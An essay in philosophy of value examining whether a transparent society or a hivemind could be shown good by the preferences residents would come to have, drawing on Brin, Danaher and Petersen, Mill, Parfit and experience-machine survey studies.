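# Judging a Proposed Utopia by Whether People Would Come to Accept Losing Privacy or Individuality

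## What is the trade, and how could changed preferences test it?

In many descriptions of an ideal society, people would have to give up something they now value. This may be privacy, meaning control over who can observe them, enter their space or know their thoughts and affairs, or individuality, meaning being a separate person with one's own point of view, aims and way of life. A defender of such a society may promise that although people dislike the idea now, they will find that way of life fulfilling once they live it and will not want to go back. This raises a question in the theory of value: can a preference that people would acquire only by living in a society show that the society is a good one?

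### Two cases

The milder case is a transparent society, in which everyone's conduct and records, including those of officials, are open to everyone else, but people remain individuals with separate minds. A government that watches its subjects while hiding its own conduct does not qualify. The phrase is the title of a 1998 book by David Brin. Anders and Reinecke, in *Would You Give Up Your Privacy to Live in Utopia?*, summarise Brin's hope as mutual exposure, in which cameras and networks expose the powerful as much as the powerless.

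The stronger case is a hivemind society, in which technology joins people's reasoning, experience or both, to some degree, into a collective mind. *In Defence of the Hivemind Society*, by the philosophers Danaher and Petersen, argues that joining one could be desirable and measures the joining along two dimensions. *Rational unity* is the degree to which a group works as a single rational agent, with common beliefs, desires, intentions and deliberation. *Phenomenological unity* is the degree to which its members have the same experience, so that in some sense they see, hear or feel the same thing. Either can be brief or lasting, and can involve a few mental states or many. A good surgical team has a lot of rational unity during an operation but almost no phenomenological unity. Two people who shared touch sensations through implants, but disagreed about politics and money, would have a lot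 of phenomenological unity and little rational unity.

Danaher and Petersen use "hivemind" in two senses. In the broad sense, individual agents together form a further agent that has some moral significance, so couples, teams and companies may already qualify. In the narrow sense, the members have dissolved into the collective, so that nobody could recover them as separate agents and they no longer have moral value of their own. Danaher and Petersen see no sharp line between the two senses, and think moral weight shifts gradually from the members to the whole as the members merge further. Size does not matter, since they count even two people as a society. They illustrate the narrow sense with an imagined collective like the Borg, the *Star Trek* villains who absorb other species by force, except that this one lets each person on Earth choose whether to join.

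The evidence that any of this is feasible is uneven. Group agency is common, although Danaher and Petersen concede that in large groups it is often tenuous and temporary. For shared experience, they point to experiments that sent signals from one brain to another, and to the rubber hand illusion, in which a person seems to feel what happens to a fake hand. Neither comes close to two people having one experience, because the experiments only pass a signal between brains and the illusion only misleads one person about the limits of their own body. The narrow hivemind is a thought experiment for now, and the intermediate degrees are the ones people might face.

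Privacy and individuality need not go together. Another of Anders and Reinecke's examples is Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars* (1956), in which a community of telepaths have close mental contact but keep their mental privacy, because they enter a stranger's mind only by invitation. Members of a transparent society would have very little privacy and no such contact.

### An old proposal

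Writers have described versions of this trade since antiquity. In the *Republic* (1930 translation), Plato gives the guardians of his ideal city common meals, almost no private property, and houses that anyone may enter at will. Aristotle replied in the *Politics* that a city is by nature a plurality and that too much unity destroys it, as harmony is lost when it becomes unison. He also wanted to count the advantages citizens would lose alongside the evils they would escape. In More's *Utopia*, the doors of houses open easily and admit anybody, and the inhabitants exchange houses by lot every ten years. In *A Modern Utopia*, Wells (1905) expected the need for privacy to fade and proposed taxing privacy in the meantime. In the passage that Anders and Reinecke quote, the tax on private space beyond the house might rise with the square of the area, so that a garden twice as large would be taxed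 four times as much. In Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), the state conditions citizens to like the lives it assigns them and supplies a drug for when they are discontented.

Plato, Wells and Huxley describe different trades. Plato asks only one class to make the sacrifice, partly to stop the strong from preying on the people they protect. Wells lets people buy privacy. Huxley's citizens are the hard case for anyone relying on what people come to prefer, because most of them would sincerely say they like things as they are.

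### The argument in premises

Put as an argument, the defender's promise has two premises and a conclusion:

(1) People living in the arrangement would prefer it.

(2) What people would prefer under suitable conditions is good for them.

(3) So the arrangement is good for them.

The argument has a gap. Premise 1 is about people who live in the arrangement, while premise 2 is about people in suitable conditions. The conclusion follows only if the residents are in suitable conditions when they form their preference, so whether it follows depends on what "suitable" means.

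If any conditions will do, a survey might establish premise 1, but premise 2 is false. Derek Parfit's drug example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry, shows why. The drug is free and always available. It gives no pleasure, but anyone who starts taking it wakes each morning with a strong desire for it and suffers badly without it. Every day, users will prefer to have their dose, but it doesn't follow that starting was good for them. A society that affected its members in the same way would satisfy premise 1 almost unanimously.

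Strict conditions make Premise 2 much easier to believe but Premise 1 much harder to establish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) entry includes one strict standard, Richard Arneson's account of "ideally considered" preferences, which are those a person would have after thorough deliberation, with full pertinent information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. Under this standard, Premise 1 has to describe what residents would prefer in that state, and there is no easy way to work this out from the preferences and circumstances they actually have.

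Calling conditions suitable whenever they lead people to prefer what is good for them would make premise 2 true by definition, but then only someone who already knew what was good for people could apply the test, and that person would not need it. A defender has to name conditions that real people can meet, that rule out the drug, and that can be described without assuming that the society is good.

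A preference is also a comparison between two things, so it carries little information if the person has no idea what one of them is like. The standard example is an orphan monk who has lived in a monastery since childhood. He is offered work outside as a cook or a gardener and chooses to remain a monk, with no conception of what he is turning down. People born into a hivemind would be in the same position, and so are people today who prefer to stay separate, since none of them has ever shared a mind with anyone. Even somebody who knew both lives might have no settled preference if they could not weigh never being lonely against having a mind of their own.

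### Good for whom?

Even a sound argument for (3) would not show that the arrangement is best overall. "Good for them" refers to what philosophers call prudential value, which is how well a life goes for the person living it. In the *Republic*, Adeimantus, one of the speakers, objects that the guardians do not seem very happy without land, fine houses or money. Socrates answers that it would not surprise him if they were, but that he designed the city for the happiness of the whole and not of any one class. Plato thus treats what is good for the guardians and what is best overall as separate questions, and they can have different answers. An arrangement could suit its members and harm outsiders, or leave its members worse off in some way and still be worth having for everyone else's sake.

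A person's preference for a society can reflect what she thinks is good for others as well as what is good for her. A woman in a transparent society may prefer it because open records protect strangers from corrupt officials, even though she hates being watched. Her preference counts in favour of openness, but it does not support (3). Even if (3) were true, it would not entitle anyone to impose the arrangement. A person can consistently believe that something is good for people and that nobody may interfere in their lives to provide it. Danaher and Petersen ask for consent, and for freedom to withdraw wherever people keep enough individuality to use it. They also think it may be wise for people to try moderate degrees of merging before any irreversible step.

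If the members of the narrow hivemind dissolve, nobody remains who gave up the old life and now prefers the new one. Aristotle made a similar point about the lovers in Plato's *Symposium* who long to grow together into one. He thought that if they did, one or both would certainly perish. Danaher and Petersen come close to this view when they compare full dissolution to consensual suicide or euthanasia, except that parts of the person's mind would carry on inside the collective. The collective might well prefer its own existence, but that would show at most what is good for the collective. The argument therefore applies straightforwardly only to degrees of merging in which the members are still there to benefit.

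### Contentment, preference and endorsement

"They would prefer it" can refer loosely to three states of mind. Contentment is a feeling that requires no comparison and very little thought. Preference is the ranking of one option above another. Endorsement is a considered judgement that an arrangement is good. A man in a transparent society might be content because he never thinks about the cameras. He might prefer staying to exile, the only alternative, and still judge, when a friend presses him, that the whole system is bad. An *adaptive preference* is one that has adjusted to the options a person has, and philosophers disagree about when this makes it a poor guide to that person's good.

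Even counting endorsements becomes difficult in a hivemind. Agreement among a thousand people carries weight when each of them could have judged otherwise. The more rational unity they have, the closer their judgements come to being a single judgement.

### What three theories make of premise 2

Hedonism holds that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Hedonists therefore reject premise 2 as a principle, because they think enjoyment makes a life good, whether or not the person prefers that life. Preferences are useful evidence so far as people prefer what they enjoy. On this view, the source of enjoyment doesn't affect its value, so if Huxley's citizens really do enjoy their lives, they are doing well.

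Many people take that result as a reason to reject hedonism, and Robert Nozick's experience machine strengthens the objection. For the rest of someone's life, the machine would give them whatever experiences they thought most valuable, and they would never know that none of it was real. Nozick thought plugging in would be a mistake because we want to do things and be a certain way, not just have the experience of it. Hedonists can reply that people get more pleasure out of life if they care about things other than pleasure, which would explain the intuition against plugging in without making it true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on well-being treats the dispute as unresolved, which also makes Huxley's citizens hard to judge.

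According to desire theories, a person does well by getting what they want. This seems to match premise 2, but whether it does depends on the version of the theory. If the sum of satisfied desires is what counts, a society can benefit its members by giving them cravings that it can easily meet, and Parfit's drug is good for its users. Some versions avoid this result about the drug by giving priority to desires about the shape of one's whole life. Others handle the case of the monk by counting what a person would want if they knew all the non-evaluative facts. Even with full information, a person could have strange desires. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns, and philosophers disagree about whether that life would be best for her.

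The informed version also requires that the person actually have the desire, which matters for any proposed utopia. A man who loves his solitude might not want to merge now, even though he would if he knew everything about merging. Merging would then satisfy no desire of his, so on this theory it could benefit him only once he came to want it.

According to objective-list theories, some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person even apart from any pleasure they bring or desire they satisfy. Premise 2 then fails as a principle, because people can prefer a life that lacks these goods. If autonomy belongs on the list, contented residents who no longer direct their own lives are missing something good. Such a list may not favour separateness, though, since a merged life might contain more knowledge or closer friendship than a separate one. Residents' views can still count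 as evidence, because the people who draw up the list can rely only on reflective judgement.

Some philosophers combine the approaches and hold that the goods on the list benefit a person only if that person also enjoys or wants them. On this view, a society is not good for residents who neither enjoy nor want anything it gives them. Even if residents love the society, its defender must still show that what they love is worth having.

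### How preferences change, and whom to ask

A person's preference can change because the facts have changed while their values have not (a *change of circumstance*), or because their values have changed (a *change of value*). A model by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences describes, helps to separate the two. Each possible state of the world has a fixed value for the person, and an option's worth is the average of those values, weighted by how probable each state is if the person takes that option. New information changes the probabilities but not the values.

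Suppose a woman values her present society at 0, a transparent society without abuses at 10, and a transparent society with abuses at −20. If she thinks abuses are as likely as not, she values transparency at half of 10 plus half of −20, which is −5, and refuses it. If she then learns that the abuses do not happen, she values it at 10 and accepts it without changing her standards. Her neighbour wants some part of his life to be unseen, so he values even the transparent society without abuses at −3, and no information about abuses would have persuaded him to accept it. If he is glad of the society ten years later, living there has changed how he values it, and his earlier self has no obvious reason to regard that change as a correction.

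There are four groups whose preferences one might consult:

- People now, who know what they would give up but have never lived in the proposed society, and who may favour the present state because it is the present state (*status quo bias*).
- People afterwards, whose approval is *retrospective endorsement*, and for whom the change may have been a *transformative experience*: one that nobody can know in advance and that changes what the person cares about.
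- People who know both lives, whom John Stuart Mill called "competent judges" when he wanted to rank one kind of pleasure above another.
- Idealised versions of people, with full information and clear reasoning, whose *idealised preferences* others have to infer because nobody can interview them.

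## Would privacy and individuality still matter in a good society?

The woman who refused the transparent society until she learned that nobody abused it wants privacy only as protection. The neighbour who refused the society regardless also wants privacy for its own sake. If she is right, people in a safe transparent society have lost nothing, because their circumstances have removed the need for privacy. But they have lost something if he is right, even if their values have changed so that none of them minds. To interpret a resident's approval, one has to know which reasons for privacy and individuality would still hold in a good society.

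The woman's reasoning works only if safety lasts. With her values of 10 and −20, she should accept transparency only if she thinks the chance of abuse is below one in three. Suppose the government has a 1 per cent chance of turning abusive each year, and she values a society where this ever happens at −20. The chance that it will have happened passes one in three in the forty-first year. Since nobody can make people forget what they have read in open records, she has a reason to want privacy as insurance even while everyone around her behaves well. From here on, we assume that the good society stays good.

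A thought experiment by the philosopher Mayes, in *Privacy in a Transparent Society*, tests the neighbour's view. Mayes imagines a benign voyeur who can find out everything about you but cannot harm you or tell anyone who might. He thinks no rational person who understood this would stay disturbed for long, and concludes that nobody violates your rights just by knowing things about you. But he allows that privacy, in some looser sense than a right, may be a good worth striving for. The neighbour could agree that the voyeur does him no wrong and still, without fearing anything, wish to be alone with his grief. Anyone who shares that wish has some reason to think privacy matters for more than preventing harm.

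An intermediate position is that privacy is a means to something other than safety, such as friendship or clear thinking. A perfectly safe society might not provide these in any other way.

### Privacy as protection

Many familiar reasons for privacy are about other people's misconduct. Santa Clara University's *why we care about privacy* notes that employers are far less likely to hire people with an arrest record, even after an acquittal, and that people with damaging secrets are vulnerable to blackmail. These reasons would disappear in a society with fair employers and no blackmailers.

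Other protective reasons for privacy apply even when everyone behaves well. James Rachels, in *Why Privacy Is Important* (1975), mentions the chess player Bobby Fischer, who would be at a disadvantage if he could not analyse an adjourned game without his opponent learning the results. A benevolent society that still had chess or examinations would need some secrets. Rachels also mentions embarrassment, which a kind audience might reduce but not remove.

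Privacy can also hide abuse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy* entry, Catharine MacKinnon and other feminist critics argue that privacy has shielded men who harm women at home, while Anita Allen replies that abolishing it would expose women's domestic lives to intrusion by the state. This dispute matters less in a society where everyone is benevolent, because exposure no longer has its main benefit or its main danger. A defender of the transparent society therefore needs to claim that people behave well because of openness.

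### Brin's argument for mutual transparency

In *The Transparent Society*, David Brin describes two future cities with cameras on every lamppost. In one, the pictures go only to the police. In the other, any citizen can look through any camera, including those in police headquarters. Brin thinks surveillance technology will spread regardless of the law, and that bans would mostly bind ordinary people while the powerful kept watching in secret. He argues that the realistic choice is between being watched by an elite and being able to watch them back, and that the second makes officials answerable. He also expects people to restrain themselves, as diners in a restaurant avoid staring because others would catch them.

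The security expert Bruce Schneier replied in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* (2008) that equal access to information does not give people equal power. A police officer who demands your identification can look you up and detain you, but seeing his identification gives you no comparable power over him. Brin could answer that citizens gain power together, through courts, elections and the press, but those institutions must work well before openness can protect anyone.

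Even if Brin is right, he has shown only that mutual surveillance is better than one-way surveillance, not that it is better than privacy in a society that could choose privacy. His second city also keeps cameras out of many indoor places, so it exposes people less than a society in which everyone can see all conduct.

Mayes defends a position close to Brin's. He thinks the right to privacy is a right to the personal space people need to think and decide without undue interference. A watcher who stays unnoticed and never uses what he learns doesn't disturb that space, but a person who knows she is being stared at finds it harder to think and starts to act for the audience. Members of a transparent society know that anyone may be watching at any time, and if this knowledge disturbs their thinking, it does so even when every observer is kind. Mayes accepts that observers have a duty not to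 intrude unnecessarily, but whether observing this duty would be enough is an empirical question about how people react to being observable.

### Privacy and other people

Rachels thought people also need privacy to have different kinds of relationships. People behave differently with a spouse, an employer and a child, and they can do so because they control who knows what about them and who has access to them. Without that control, he feared, relationships would become more alike. This can happen even if nobody misuses what they learn. For example, a teacher may become more guarded with her friends if her pupils can watch their evenings together.

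The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Milan Kundera on a real case from around 1970, when the Czechoslovak police broadcast private conversations between Jan Prochazka and a professor he liked to drink with, to discredit Prochazka. At first it nearly worked, because Prochazka said in private the sort of coarse and silly things everyone says. Then listeners realised that the real scandal was the broadcast. The police were malicious, but a well-meaning broadcast would also have ended the kind of conversation the two men were having. But listeners came to see that everyone talks this way, and a society where everyone knew this from the start might let people keep doing so. Rachels's reason for valuing privacy therefore still applies in a transparent society, though tact could partly replace the control people now have over who hears them.

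Charles Fried went further and argued that love, friendship and trust are impossible without privacy. He held that intimacy means sharing information about oneself that one does not share with everyone and has a right to keep from anyone. Privacy supplies what he called the "moral capital" that people spend on friendship and love. If all records and conduct are open, people have much less of it to spend, even if everyone is kind.

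Fried's account seems too broad, though. A patient may tell a therapist what he has told nobody else, and the two are not intimate in the way friends are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Julie Inness holds that something is intimate because it draws its meaning from love, liking or care. Two people in a transparent society could care for each other more than for anyone else, even if strangers knew all the same facts about them. But they might lack time together unobserved. Robert Gerstein argued that people need this to experience intimacy spontaneously and without shame. If he is right, Fried's conclusion still partly holds, because being watched changes the experience even when the watcher learns nothing new.

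Jeffrey Reiman, in *Privacy, Intimacy, and Personhood* (1976), traced the value of privacy to something more basic than relationships. He saw privacy as a social ritual. When adults knock on a child's door or let her keep her thoughts to herself, they teach her that her body and mind are hers, which helps turn an infant into a person. The same ritual later confirms to adults that others respect them as persons. Keeping people safe would not replace it. Perhaps a transparent society could teach the lesson through other rituals, such as letting children make their own decisions while everyone watches. If it could not, the test would have a serious problem, because people who grew up there might approve of their society only because they had never fully developed a point of view from which to disapprove.

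Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of the setting in which the person gave the information. A patient who tells a doctor about an illness, for example, expects the doctor to consult a specialist, but not to tell the patient's employer. A society whose norms required openness everywhere would not automatically pass, because Nissenbaum also asks whether new norms serve the purposes of a setting as well as the old ones did. Openness in medicine might pass if the only reason for confidentiality was fear of employers. Openness would fail for letters of recommendation, because referees write less honestly when the student can read what they say. These letters would have the same purpose in a benevolent society, and kind referees may find candour even harder.

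### Mill on individuality

The best-known argument for individuality is in chapter 3 of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill calls individuality one of the elements of well-being. He argues that it matters even when a society's customs are good and suit the person, because someone who follows them merely as customs develops none of the qualities that distinguish a human being. In his view, observation, judgement and self-control improve only with use, and people use them when they make choices. He says human nature is like a tree that has to grow on all sides, not a machine built to a model.

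This reason still applies in full in a good society, because Mill already assumes that the customs are good. A transparent society can leave room for such choices, since people remain separate. But Mill worried that the pressure of opinion could stifle individuality as effectively as law, and a person whose every oddity is on record faces more of that pressure. Mayes expects openness to make people more tolerant of harmless differences. Either could happen, and a benevolent public might be overbearing because it cares so much about how each member lives.

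Mill's second argument is that others can learn from people who live differently. Somebody has to start new practices and notice when old ones have stopped making sense, and different ways of life provide evidence about which work. In chapter 2 he argues similarly that without dissent, people who hold a true opinion come to hold it as a dead dogma and forget the reasons for it. His argument would stop applying only in a society that had nothing left to learn and knew it. Dissent may also need some privacy, since people who intend to break an unjust law can hardly plan it in full view. Malloggi (2017) suggests that citizens without privacy may lose the capacity for civil disobedience. A good society would rarely need civil disobedience, but it would still need some way to discover its mistakes.

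### Can there be intimacy without two people?

In the hivemind society, people would give up some or all of the separateness that Mill valued. Danaher and Petersen argue from the history of moral change that people should keep an open mind about this, then offer four reasons to think merging is desirable. They claim only that a hivemind would secure some important goods and compensate for significant losses, because every way of life sacrifices some goods, as a devoted parent may sacrifice a career.

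They begin with intimacy. Friends and lovers want to know each other fully, but their minds remain separate. Danaher and Petersen quote Ernest Becker, who wrote that people keep bumping into one another's exteriors and that for most people even sex only joins exteriors. Sharing experiences directly would remove this barrier.

The obvious objection to merging as a form of intimacy is that intimacy requires two people. Danaher and Petersen reply that partial merging leaves the partners some individuality, and that the idea of intimacy doesn't rule out complete merging. People who seek intimacy try to get past the surface to the real person, they argue, and complete merging takes this to its logical extreme.

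The first answer is persuasive. *When Two Become One* (Zohny and Savulescu, 2024) describes Krista and Tatiana Hogan, conjoined twins whose brains are connected. Each can report what the other's eyes see and locate a touch on the other's body. When Tatiana eats something Krista dislikes, Krista tastes it and objects, which suggests that they still have two points of view. The paper also imagines a "harmonized pair", who use brain interfaces to exchange some thoughts and feelings but remain distinct and choose what to share. Such a couple might well be closer than any couple today, but they would keep privacy in the sense of control, so their closeness is no argument for giving it up.

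The second answer fails because a goal can be worth approaching even if reaching its limit would eliminate it. A woman who wants to understand her sister better does not want to become her, and if the two fused, neither would have a sister to understand.

Even a complete exchange of information is also not enough for intimacy. The two hemispheres of an ordinary brain exchange far more information than any couple does. Paul Churchland, whom Danaher and Petersen quote, suggested that people with linked brains would understand each other as the hemispheres do. Yet nobody thinks a person's hemispheres are intimate with each other. When surgeons sever the connection between them, signs of two points of view can appear. Zohny and Savulescu report that when researchers asked each hemisphere of one such patient, a boy, about his future, the right chose to be an automobile racer and the left chose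 to be a draftsman. Intimacy requires two minds that can care about each other, and a complete merger would leave only one.

Merging slowly does not help either. According to Zohny and Savulescu, a rapid and radical merger would be a kind of death for the earlier identities, while a gradual one might preserve enough psychological connection for both to persist. But even if both people survived in this sense, they would be a single mind and so could not be intimate with each other. The argument from intimacy therefore supports partial merging and counts against complete merging.

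### Achievement, impartiality and meaning

Danaher and Petersen's second argument is that hiveminds would achieve more. Individuals survive by using their culture's shared tools and techniques, and modern science increasingly depends on teams in which no one understands the whole project. They think research is also becoming harder, in which case people may need more rational unity to keep making progress. They add that finding a cure for cancer matters much more than which individual finds it.

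That last point is hard to deny, but it supports better cooperation, which may not require a common mind. Keeping minds separate can even improve decisions. Suppose three advisers each have a 70 per cent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question and make their mistakes independently. The majority will be right 78.4 per cent of the time. If the advisers merge into one mind that is still 70 per cent reliable, they lose this advantage. A well-designed hivemind might therefore keep some of its parts independent to catch errors, which would preserve some of the variety that Mill wanted.

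The third argument is that losing individuality could make people more impartial. Derek Parfit argued that a person's identity over time is a chain of overlapping mental states with no deeper fact behind it. When he came to believe this, he felt less imprisoned in himself and closer to other people. Some Buddhists think that attachment to the self causes greed, pride and suffering. Danaher and Petersen conclude that members of a unified hivemind would achieve perfect impartial altruism, though they concede that individualism also supports virtues such as responsibility and courage.

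But a completely merged mind that cares for all its parts is only looking after itself. Altruism requires acting for someone else's sake, and for a hivemind, the only others would be those outside it, toward whom it might be as selfish as anyone. Parfit became more concerned for others without merging with them, which suggests that people can gain much of the benefit of merging by changing how they think about themselves.

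The fourth argument is about meaning. Some philosophers think a meaningful life needs satisfaction, some think it must bring about something valuable, and some require both. Danaher and Petersen see no reason a collective could not meet these conditions. They also cite Robert Nozick's idea that people find meaning by going beyond their limits and joining something larger. They suggest that members might share in the collective's much longer life, as companies outlive their founders.

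This shows that a hivemind world could contain meaning, but not whose meaning it would be. A founder doesn't live longer because her company outlasts her. Likewise, a person who dissolves into a collective that lasts for ten thousand years benefits only if she is still there in some sense that matters to her. Partial merging avoids this problem, and someone who devotes herself to an orchestra or a church already has much of what Nozick described.

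### Three objections and the replies

Danaher and Petersen then answer three objections. The first is that people cannot easily abandon individualism. Christine Korsgaard argues that, whatever the metaphysics of the self, a person has to reconcile the different drives within one body into one plan of action, and so must act as a single agent. Tim Christie argues that morality has to respect the fact that humans are physically separate organisms.

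Danaher and Petersen make four replies:

- People already form cultural hives, in which no individual can picture the final result. But taking part in these does not stop anyone from being a separate person.
- Some people do not experience themselves as individualism would predict. The philosopher Galen Strawson says he has no strong sense of being the same self over time. But he could be a series of short-lived selves and still be separate, at every moment, from the people around him.
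- Korsgaard and Christie both accept that their arguments depend on current technology. This is the best of the replies. If separateness matters only because each body needs its own plan, then technology that removed the need would be a change of circumstance. But Mill's reasons for individuality do not depend on that need.
- A hivemind could itself be a larger individual, so the values of individualism would pass to it. Yet the collective's individuality does not compensate the members who lost theirs, and a world with only one such individual would have nobody to learn from.

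The second objection comes from history. Communist and nationalist regimes put the group above the individual, and millions of people suffered. Danaher and Petersen reply that these regimes were not trying to create a group mind, that much of the suffering came from coercion and a willingness to sacrifice people for utopia, and that the attempts may have failed because separateness was then a practical necessity. They are right that the aims were different, but the critic is worried about treating people as expendable parts of a whole, which a regime can do whatever its aim. The suggestion that technology could end the need for separateness makes this worry worse. People who suffered under those regimes could at least resent it, and their resentment was evidence that something had gone wrong. A technology that merged them with the collective might remove that resentment without correcting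 the mistake.

The third objection is that consent makes no sense here, either because it belongs to an individualist morality or because joining would be like selling oneself into slavery. Danaher and Petersen respond convincingly to the first version that people who have not merged still live under that morality, so it governs the transition. They respond to the second that slavery is terrible partly because the slave keeps a sense of self without freedom. They say members who keep their individuality could withdraw, and members who lose it completely would not be trapped in that way.

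That leaves the stages in between. Zohny and Savulescu list psychological domination among the possible harms of merging, and note that deeper mergers may leave each person with less voluntary control. A woman who has merged halfway with a stronger-willed partner may be free to leave but never want to, because his desires now shape her deliberation. Her consent on the first day was plainly her own, but each later consent is less clearly hers, even though she knows much more about what she is agreeing to.

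A reason for privacy or individuality can stop applying because society meets the need behind it, or because nobody is left who could have that need. Only the first counts in the society's favour. The table shows whether each reason would still apply in a benevolent transparent society and in a benevolent hivemind.

| Reason | Does it survive in a transparent society? | Does it survive in a hivemind society? |
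|---|---|---|
| Protection from abuse | No, if safety lasts | Partial merging: yes, if one member can dominate another. Complete merging: no members left to protect from each other |
| Different relationships | Yes, though tact may replace some control | Partial: yes. Complete: no relationships between members |
| Intimacy | Partly: care can remain, but being watched may spoil spontaneity | Partial: yes, as a reason to keep two points of view. Complete: intimacy itself is lost |
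| Becoming a person | Yes, unless other rituals do the same work | Partial: yes, more strongly. Complete: no separate persons |
| Norms that fit a context | Yes, where a practice needs confidentiality | Partial: yes. Complete: no separate parties |
| Developing oneself by choosing | Yes, and public pressure may threaten it | Partial: yes. Complete: only the collective chooses |
| Variety, dissent and social learning | Yes, while the society can make mistakes | Yes, since even a single mind needs some way to find its errors |

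## What do people's answers today tell us?

If someone offered people a transparent society or a hivemind today, most would probably refuse. They might refuse because they value privacy and individuality for reasons that would still hold in a good society. But they might also refuse because they dislike anything unfamiliar, or because they misjudge how they would feel living there. A refusal is good evidence against the society only if it doesn't come from mistakes like these.

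### What people like in a utopia

In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Karnofsky describes trying to find a utopia with broad appeal. He collected the most appealing descriptions he could find, added some of his own, and had several hundred people rate them online. None averaged as high as 4 on a five-point scale. The highest-rated was about freedom: people can do whatever they want as long as they don't interfere with anyone else's life, and technology has made everyone rich enough to afford what they want. This surprised Karnofsky because his respondents were overwhelmingly on the political left. A utopia he had written around government did very badly.

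People rated single features much higher than whole societies. In his follow-up, *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky reports that "no one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and "there is no discrimination by race or gender" all scored 4.5 or higher.

One reason for the gap may be that a full description gives people more to object to. If a utopia has ten features, and each one independently puts off a tenth of readers, only about 35 per cent will have no objection to any of them. Another possible reason is that "no one goes hungry" describes a benefit but not what people would have to give up for it. If a survey asks people whether they want a society without corruption, we learn little about whether they would open their own bank records to get it. Fathom's *AI Governance* similarly says that almost everyone agrees with abstract principles in polls on the future of AI, so Fathom asked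 Americans what they would give up for the future they prefer.

The survey is weak evidence about freedom in particular, because the winning description also said that everyone is happy, wealthy and fulfilled, with strong friendships, and respondents may have been rating those features. *What if AI development goes well*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the result to show that people dislike utopias that leave no room for different ways of life. Averages also hide disagreement. If half the respondents gave a society 5 and the other half gave it 2, it would average 3.5, even though half loved it. A society that people could join or leave might appeal to that half.

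### Dull, homogeneous and alien

Karnofsky thinks utopias score badly because they are hard to describe. They sound dull because they lack conflict and challenge. They sound homogeneous because an author can describe only a few ways of life in detail, and any particular way of life appeals to few people. They also sound alien because an imagined world seems to lack many things that people value about their present lives but cannot easily name. His example is *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's novel about a planned community whose members work four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on art, sport and other interests. Karnofsky finds that almost every sentence in a summary of the novel sounds like an improvement, yet he pictures a community with fake smiles and a vague pressure not to complain.

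This explains away people's dislike only if the unattractive feature belongs to the description and not to the society itself. Suppose a reader thinks a transparent society sounds dull because the author left out its football rivalries and failed love affairs. A longer description would remove her objection. But if people in that society avoided quarrels because everyone could watch them, it really would have less conflict, and she would have noticed a real drawback.

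Homogeneity is a more serious problem for the hivemind than for the transparent society. A transparent society could contain monks, gamblers and mountaineers, and a fuller description of it could include them all. But a hivemind with a lot of rational unity would be somewhat homogeneous by design, so someone who dislikes it for that reason has understood the proposal correctly.

Strangeness is the hardest to assess. Karnofsky points out that today's world might sound like a horrible dystopia to most people who lived a thousand years ago, although he thinks it is probably much better than theirs. If so, horror at an unfamiliar society is weak evidence that it is bad. But the people who now judge the modern world to be better grew up in it, so the example relies on the same kind of later approval that a defender of utopia wants to use. It is also sensible to be wary of strange societies, because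 people who can't list everything they value can't check whether a new society would preserve it. Karnofsky himself thinks people are justified in resisting a very different world if they haven't reached it through a series of smaller steps.

### The experience machine in both directions

Researchers have studied a similar trade in more detail with Nozick's experience machine, which offers enjoyable experiences in return for giving up contact with reality. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2014) reports that only 16 per cent of 79 students said they would plug in when given Nozick's original version. *Nozick's experience machine* (Hindriks and Douven, 2018) used a shorter version, and 29 per cent accepted.

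Many of these refusals had little to do with a preference for reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of the people who refused in Weijers's study rejected something the scenario told them to assume, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Others cited responsibilities to their families, although Nozick had told readers to set these aside. Philosophers do not seem to follow the instructions much better. Among people who chose reality in a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, 46 per cent of philosophers and 39 per cent of laypeople failed to follow them. A survey about a transparent society would probably have the same problem, because many people would still worry about abuse of the records if told to assume there was none.

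De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the question by telling students to imagine that they had lived their whole lives inside a machine and asking whether they wanted to leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported the results for three versions. Fifty-four per cent chose to leave when told nothing about their real lives, 13 per cent when told they were really in a maximum-security prison, and 50 per cent when told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

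84 per cent of Weijers's students wanted to stay in reality, while about half of De Brigard's wanted to stay in the machine, even when life outside would be pleasant. If people cared only about reality and pleasure, it should not matter which side they start from. De Brigard attributes this to status quo bias and concludes that refusing Nozick's offer is no evidence that people value reality. In a 2025 chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter*, he adds that aversion to risk may also affect the answers.

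That conclusion is too strong for the data. Weijers (2018) notes in *Experience Machine Experiments* that De Brigard had only 24 students in each condition. With so few students, a result of 50 per cent is compatible with a true figure from about 31 to 69 per cent. The prison result shows little about status quo bias, since people have an obvious reason to avoid prison. A person who leaves the machine may also lose everybody she has ever known, and if she stays because she loves them, she is not showing status quo bias.

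Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that De Brigard's reversed version makes the machine the status quo, so any status quo bias now favours the machine. Comparing answers to the two versions can show that a bias exists, but neither version gives an unbiased answer.

Weijers tried to remove status quo bias by asking about a stranger named Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all of Boris's most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine, and he must now choose one life permanently. Of 82 people, 54.5 per cent thought the machine would be best for him. That is about 40 percentage points more than for Nozick's version. Weijers found that removing distractions from the scenario added 16 points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself added 12, and dividing the stranger's past between the two lives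 added another 12. Choosing for a stranger may also weaken status quo bias, so the bias could account for 12 to 24 of the 40 points, which leaves many of the refusals to be explained by other causes.

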